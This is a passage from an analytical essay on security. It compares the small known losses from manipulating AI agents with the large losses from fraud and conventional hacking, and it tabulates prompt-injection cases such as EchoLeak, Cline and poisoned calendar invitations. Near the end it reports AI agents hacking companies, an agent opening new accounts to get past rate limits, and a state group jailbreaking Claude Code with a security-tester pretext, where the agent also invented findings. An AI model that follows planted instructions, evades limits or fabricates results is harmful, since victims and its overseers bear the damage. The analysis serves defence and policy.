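The $518 million combines losses from the five crimes that the FBI groups as "cyber threats". Victims of fraud reported losing 34 times as much. Even if every personal data breach also began with hacking, hacking losses would total about $1.8 billion, roughly a tenth of the losses to fraud.

That comparison understates the losses from hacking. For example, the FBI recorded $32 million in losses from 3,611 complaints about ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. That is about $9,000 per complaint, but the figure usually leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims report no amount. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 31 percent of ransomware victims paid, and the median payment was $139,875. If the same share of the FBI's complainants had each paid that amount, the ransoms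 alone would have come to about $157 million.

Estimates that try to include unreported losses are much higher. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The two estimates cover different crimes and use different methods, so comparing them doesn't show whether fraud or hacking costs more. Either is thousands of times larger than any known loss from manipulating an AI system.

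### Deceiving people and deceiving agents

Deception is also a common way to start a break-in. Verizon examined more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, most of them from 2025. Attackers first got in through a software flaw in 31 percent of cases, through phishing in 16 percent and with stolen credentials in 13 percent. In another 6 percent they used pretexting, inventing a situation, often over the phone, to get someone to hand over access. Some human action or mistake contributed to 62 percent of breaches. Counting later steps as well as the first, attackers abused credentials in 39 percent of breaches, according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

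Manipulating an agent resembles fraud at least as much as exploiting a software flaw. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and gets an employee to send money. The employee has permission to make the payment, just as Hardy's compiler had permission to write to the billing file. The same message could deceive an agent that pays invoices. The average loss per complaint of business email compromise in 2025 was about $123,000, far more than the hypothetical $5,000 false invoice described earlier.

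The resemblance to fraud weakens the objection that manipulation is too unreliable to become a serious crime. Most people who receive a fraudulent email ignore it, yet fraud is the largest item in the FBI's figures. Nobody has found a way to stop people from being fooled, but companies limit fraud by capping payments, requiring a second signature and phoning suppliers who send new bank details. Those checks would work equally well on an AI agent's payments, provided that somebody other than the agent carries them out.

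As AI agents take over paperwork, some of this fraud could become manipulation of AI systems, even if criminals barely change their methods. If a tenth of the losses from business email compromise came from deceiving agents instead of employees, that would be about $305 million a year, more than half of the losses the FBI recorded for its five kinds of cyber threat. This is only an illustration, and such a change might not show up in crime statistics. The FBI labeled 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, as "AI related", but that label covers criminals who used AI. Its list of crimes has no entry for deceiving an AI system, so the FBI would probably count a false invoice paid by an agent as business email compromise.

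### The costliest attacks

NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in June 2017, is the usual benchmark for a single attack. Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)* estimates the worldwide losses at more than $10 billion, about half of all losses reported to the FBI for 2025. The hackers put the malware into an update for MeDoc, tax software that many Ukrainian businesses used. It then spread through each company's internal network with the help of EternalBlue, an attack tool that the US National Security Agency may have developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked.

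NotPetya encrypted hard drives and demanded a ransom, but the demand was probably a disguise. After a week, the attackers had collected only about $10,000, and victims could not get their data back. About four-fifths of the affected systems were in Ukraine. The malware spread to the rest of the world through the networks of multinational companies with Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

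Hackers did comparable damage to the UK when they broke into the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at the end of August 2025 and halted its assembly lines for about a month. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades such events, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion. The centre's model gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The attack also hurt more than 5,000 other organisations, mostly because they supplied the company or depended on its business, rather than because the hackers had reached their computers.

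### The cases side by side

The table compares these attacks, and the MOVEit and LiteLLM break-ins, with the main cases of manipulation. The first six rows are manipulation and the last four are conventional hacking.

| Case | Authority gained | Effort needed | Time until closed | Ability to spread | Ease of reversal | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Copilot) | Reading whatever Copilot had retrieved | Expert design, then one email per victim | Four to five months | None shown | Impossible once data has left | None |
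| Calendar invitations (Gemini) | Apps, calendar, home devices | The victim's email address | Before the researchers published | Proposed but not demonstrated | Easy for a boiler, impossible for a video | None |
| Calendar invitations (Comet) | Local files, later a whole PC | One invitation | 114 days for the first flaw | None shown | Hard after a takeover | None |
| Cline | Commands on a build machine, then publishing to users | A copied issue title, then ordinary hacking | 50 days for the agent, eight more for the stolen token | About 4,000 downloads | Uninstall the package | Unwanted software |
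| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Slanting later recommendations | A free tool | No single fix | None shown | Delete the memory | Probably slight |
| Ring attacks on KataGo | None outside the game | 2,223 processor-days, then copied by hand | Months for each variant | Worked on other Go programs | Start a new game | Lost games |
| MOVEit | Running commands, copying files | Finding an unknown flaw | Four days to the first patch | 2,769 organisations | Impossible for stolen data | Mass theft of data |
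| NotPetya | Destroying data on whole networks | State hackers and a leaked tool | Main outbreak lasted two days | Spread by itself | Data mostly lost | Over $10 billion |
| Jaguar Land Rover | Stopping production | Not public | About a month to restart | Losses spread to suppliers | Months to recover | About £1.9 billion |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Passwords and cloud keys | Tampering with another tool first | 40 minutes to three hours | Anyone who installed it | Replace every exposed key | Data linked to 2,488 corporate domains |

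The times can only be compared roughly, because most of the manipulation flaws were reported confidentially, while the makers of MOVEit and LiteLLM were responding to thefts.

AI manipulation compares best with conventional hacking in how little effort it takes, and worst in its ability to spread. The largest conventional attacks spread from a single success to thousands of victims. Manipulation has contributed to an attack like this only at Cline, where ordinary hacking did the spreading. Low-effort attacks on one person at a time can add up to large losses, as fraud does, but they don't spread the way NotPetya did.

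### Reliability, shared models and repair

Planted text is less reliable than a software exploit. That is acceptable for sending spam or false invoices, but not for an attack that needs six steps in a row to succeed. If each step works 80 percent of the time, the whole sequence works only 26 percent of the time. This may be why the attacker at Cline manipulated the agent once and did the rest with conventional methods.

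The nearest equivalent to many businesses depending on MeDoc is many users depending on one model. Products from different suppliers can also share a weakness. Willison (2025) quotes the security team at Brave, a browser maker, which called indirect prompt injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". But a shared weakness doesn't give an attacker a way to deliver the attack. MeDoc's update server sent the malware to its customers automatically, while someone who finds a wording that fools a popular model must still get it in front of each user's assistant, unless many assistants read the same website or package.

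The clearest advantage of AI services over ordinary software is in repair, because customers of ordinary software must install each patch themselves. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon blames the growing number of flaws, since the typical organisation had 50 percent more critical ones to patch.

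A vendor can skip those 43 days when it fixes a central AI service, as Microsoft did with Copilot, but not when it fixes agents or frameworks that run on customers' own computers.

Conventional intruders stay longer, too. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Intruders typically went unnoticed in a network for 14 days, but the median was 122 days for spies and for North Koreans who had got jobs as IT workers. One backdoor on network devices lasted nearly 400 days. False memories planted in AI systems might last as long, but nobody has documented a real attacker using one for months to steal from a company.

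Hacking also has a mature market. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others, who steal data or demand a ransom. The median handover time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group often installed the second group's software during the original break-in. The sellers of prompt injection tools that Proofpoint found are a small beginning by comparison. There is no sign yet of a trade in already manipulated assistants.

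### Numbering, disclosure and the law

Security specialists have spent decades developing ways to handle software flaws. Each publicly known flaw gets a number in a shared catalogue and a severity score, and researchers warn the vendor privately before they publish. In 2023 Musser and colleagues reported that the specialists at their workshop thought this system could cover many AI vulnerabilities and saw no need for a separate one. Experience since then mostly supports that view. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaws and the MS-Agent flaw all have catalogue numbers, and vendors fixed several of them before the details came out.

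The arrangements work best when there is a product to repair. A number can identify Semantic Kernel's faulty search tool, and a customer can check which version fixes it. A model's tendency to accept a persuasive document as true is much harder to number. The tendency may vary with the wording and disappear after the next round of training, and every competing model may share it to some degree. Vendors can then reasonably disagree about whether a report describes a flaw at all, as OpenAI and NVIDIA did over the malicious library containing instructions for Codex.

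Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have partly adapted to AI. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Anthropic runs one programme for technical flaws in its systems and another, by invitation, for universal jailbreaks. A planted document that misleads an agent without breaking any of the model's rules does not clearly fit either category.

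Counting attacks is harder still. Musser and colleagues found that companies had no trusted forum for sharing reports of attacks on AI systems, and that many security teams lacked the machine learning expertise to recognise one. Verizon, by contrast, gets incident data from almost a hundred organisations, which describe each case in a common vocabulary. It has separate categories for hacking and for "social" attacks, which influence human behaviour. An agent that obeys a planted email fits neither category well, so two investigators could record the same incident differently, and manipulation could grow for some time before it appeared as a trend.

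The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has a similar gap. Much of it depends on whether someone accessed a computer without authorisation. A person who emails instructions to an AI assistant may never do that, because the assistant opens the files and has permission to. Another part of the law covers anyone who damages a computer by knowingly sending it a "program, information, code, or command", and damage includes any harm to the integrity or availability of data. A planted instruction to delete files could fall under that wording, but an instruction to copy them fits less easily because the originals are left unchanged.

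Musser and colleagues nevertheless advised against a new law. They thought other laws probably covered most malicious attacks already. A criminal who gets an agent to pay a false invoice, for example, has presumably committed fraud, whether or not the email that tricked the agent counts as hacking. They also feared that a law against "AI hacking" would be too broad, a concern that looks reasonable in light of later cases. A ban on text intended to influence other people's AI systems might apply to Alibaba Cloud's questions to visiting agents, to the 31 companies with "Summarize with AI" buttons, and to someone who hides a joke for chatbots on a personal website.

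In 2023 it was just as unclear who was responsible for leaving a system open to attack. The United States had no general law requiring companies to secure their systems, and courts almost never ruled clearly on who was liable for a security failure. The Federal Trade Commission had acted against many companies that failed to protect customers' data. Musser and colleagues thought it might do the same to a company that deployed an AI system with foreseeable weaknesses or exaggerated the system's resistance to attack.

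### Conventional hacking by AI

Conventional hacking is itself changing, because AI can now carry out much of a break-in. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal Slack messages, but not source code or the parameters of Anthropic's models. TechRadar reports that they used flaws in business software from other suppliers.

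According to TechRadar, the agents succeeded after Cathedral's human researchers had tried and failed for several days. The agents may have done better partly because they had an easier target. Inc. Russia, citing Anthropic, reports that the researchers first attacked Anthropic's own software and only later turned to its suppliers' products.

Anthropic said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It kept the affected services offline until the suppliers confirmed their repairs. It accused Cathedral of breaking its bug bounty rules by not disclosing everything the agents had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral reached Anthropic's secrets through the same kind of weakness that exposes other businesses, and neither company has described any manipulation of Anthropic's models.

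Perplexity faced a hostile attack a few weeks later. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an agent that spent two weeks looking for a way in. It used more than 40 disposable accounts and about 290 relay computers, and at one point sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. When Perplexity's limits stopped one account, the agent opened another. It found no way in, but related attacks took cloud credentials from two other companies, whose names are not public.

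The attacker wanted credentials that would give access to two of the latest AI models through Amazon's cloud service, at someone else's expense. The attacker used an AI agent to go after them, but the method was still conventional hacking. The agent ran on free software that anyone can download. Defenders also used AI, and Perplexity's own agent platform was the first to flag the activity.

An earlier campaign combined hacking with manipulation. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with the agent doing 80 to 90 percent of the practical work. Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* reports that the hackers got Claude to help by pretending to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They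 had jailbroken the model, but the organisations they attacked faced an ordinary intrusion, carried out very fast. The agent also invented some findings, so the hackers had to check its results.

These cases are more relevant to possible future attacks than to the breaches recorded so far. Verizon found that the typical attacker it studied used AI for 15 known techniques, but less than 2.5 percent of the malware made with AI's help used a rare technique. Kutscher likewise attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures. Both findings cover a period that ended before the attacks on Anthropic and Perplexity.

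Hackers have also begun to use the AI tools they find on computers they have already broken into. Kutscher describes QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program that looks for AI command-line tools on the victim's computer and gives them ready-made prompts to search for configuration files. Like the criminals behind TrapDoor, its makers did not need to manipulate an AI system to get in. The program uses AI tools already set up on the machine, so a conventional hacker who breaks in also gains the AI system's authority.

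### Would safer software push attackers towards manipulation?

AI also helps people find and fix flaws, which could eventually make software much harder to break into but may make it easier at first. Mandiant estimates that, on average, attackers began exploiting a flaw seven days before a patch existed. Faster discovery also gives organisations more patches to install, and they were already falling behind. Help Net Security reports that Verizon's data predates the surge in AI-assisted discovery, so AI can't explain the delays recorded so far, but it is likely to add to them.

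If software does become safer, attackers will look for the next easiest way in. Some evidence suggests that they behave this way. Email phishing accounted for only 6 percent of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, which Kutscher attributes to better automatic filtering. Attackers turned to the telephone instead, and voice phishing reached 11 percent, second only to software flaws. Verizon's much larger collection shows less change, with phishing steady at 16 percent, although its figure may include more than email. The shift is therefore plausible, but it may partly reflect the cases that Mandiant's clients bring to it.

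Those attackers switched to another way of deceiving people, not to attacking AI systems. A caller can persuade an IT help desk employee to reset a password or remove a second login check. As long as these calls keep working, safer software alone will probably lead more criminals to use them than to use prompt injection.

If an AI agent runs the help desk, attackers who used to lie to employees would naturally turn to manipulating the agent, which would have the same power to reset accounts. This shift would depend less on how secure software is than on how many of these jobs companies give to agents, and on whether the agents are easier to fool than the people they replace. A well-designed agent might refuse every reset request that lacked proof of identity, however distressed the caller sounded, but a badly designed one could repeat the same mistake with thousands of callers before anyone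 noticed.

### The four measures in late 2026

Manipulation has caused far smaller total losses than hacking. The clearest direct loss is still the $47,000 that a player won from the Freysa agent in a game designed to allow it, while the FBI's narrowest count of hacking losses is $518 million for one year. Some manipulation losses may have gone unreported, but even a total a thousand times larger than $47,000 would be less than a tenth of the FBI's figure, which is itself too low.

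Whether manipulation is more common than hacking depends on what counts as manipulation. If every spam message written to fool a filter counts, attacks on learned systems have probably outnumbered computer break-ins for years. But confirmed successful attacks on agents with real authority are few enough to list by name, while Verizon's contributors supplied data on more than 22,000 breaches for a single report.

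The worst single events also differ greatly in scale, with about 4,000 downloads of unwanted software from the false Cline release and more than $10 billion in losses from NotPetya. This comparison is less reassuring, because both spread inside an update that users trusted, and manipulation gave an attacker the first step towards distributing software this way. NotPetya also had a destructive program and a leaked tool that carried it from computer to computer, both products of conventional hacking.

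Value to states is the hardest measure to judge, and the one on which manipulation comes closest to conventional hacking. Governments have used hacking to destroy data and to spy for months at a time, and nobody has publicly tied a comparable operation to a manipulated AI assistant. But if Anthropic identified the 2025 attackers correctly, a state has found it worthwhile to deceive an AI model in order to hack faster.
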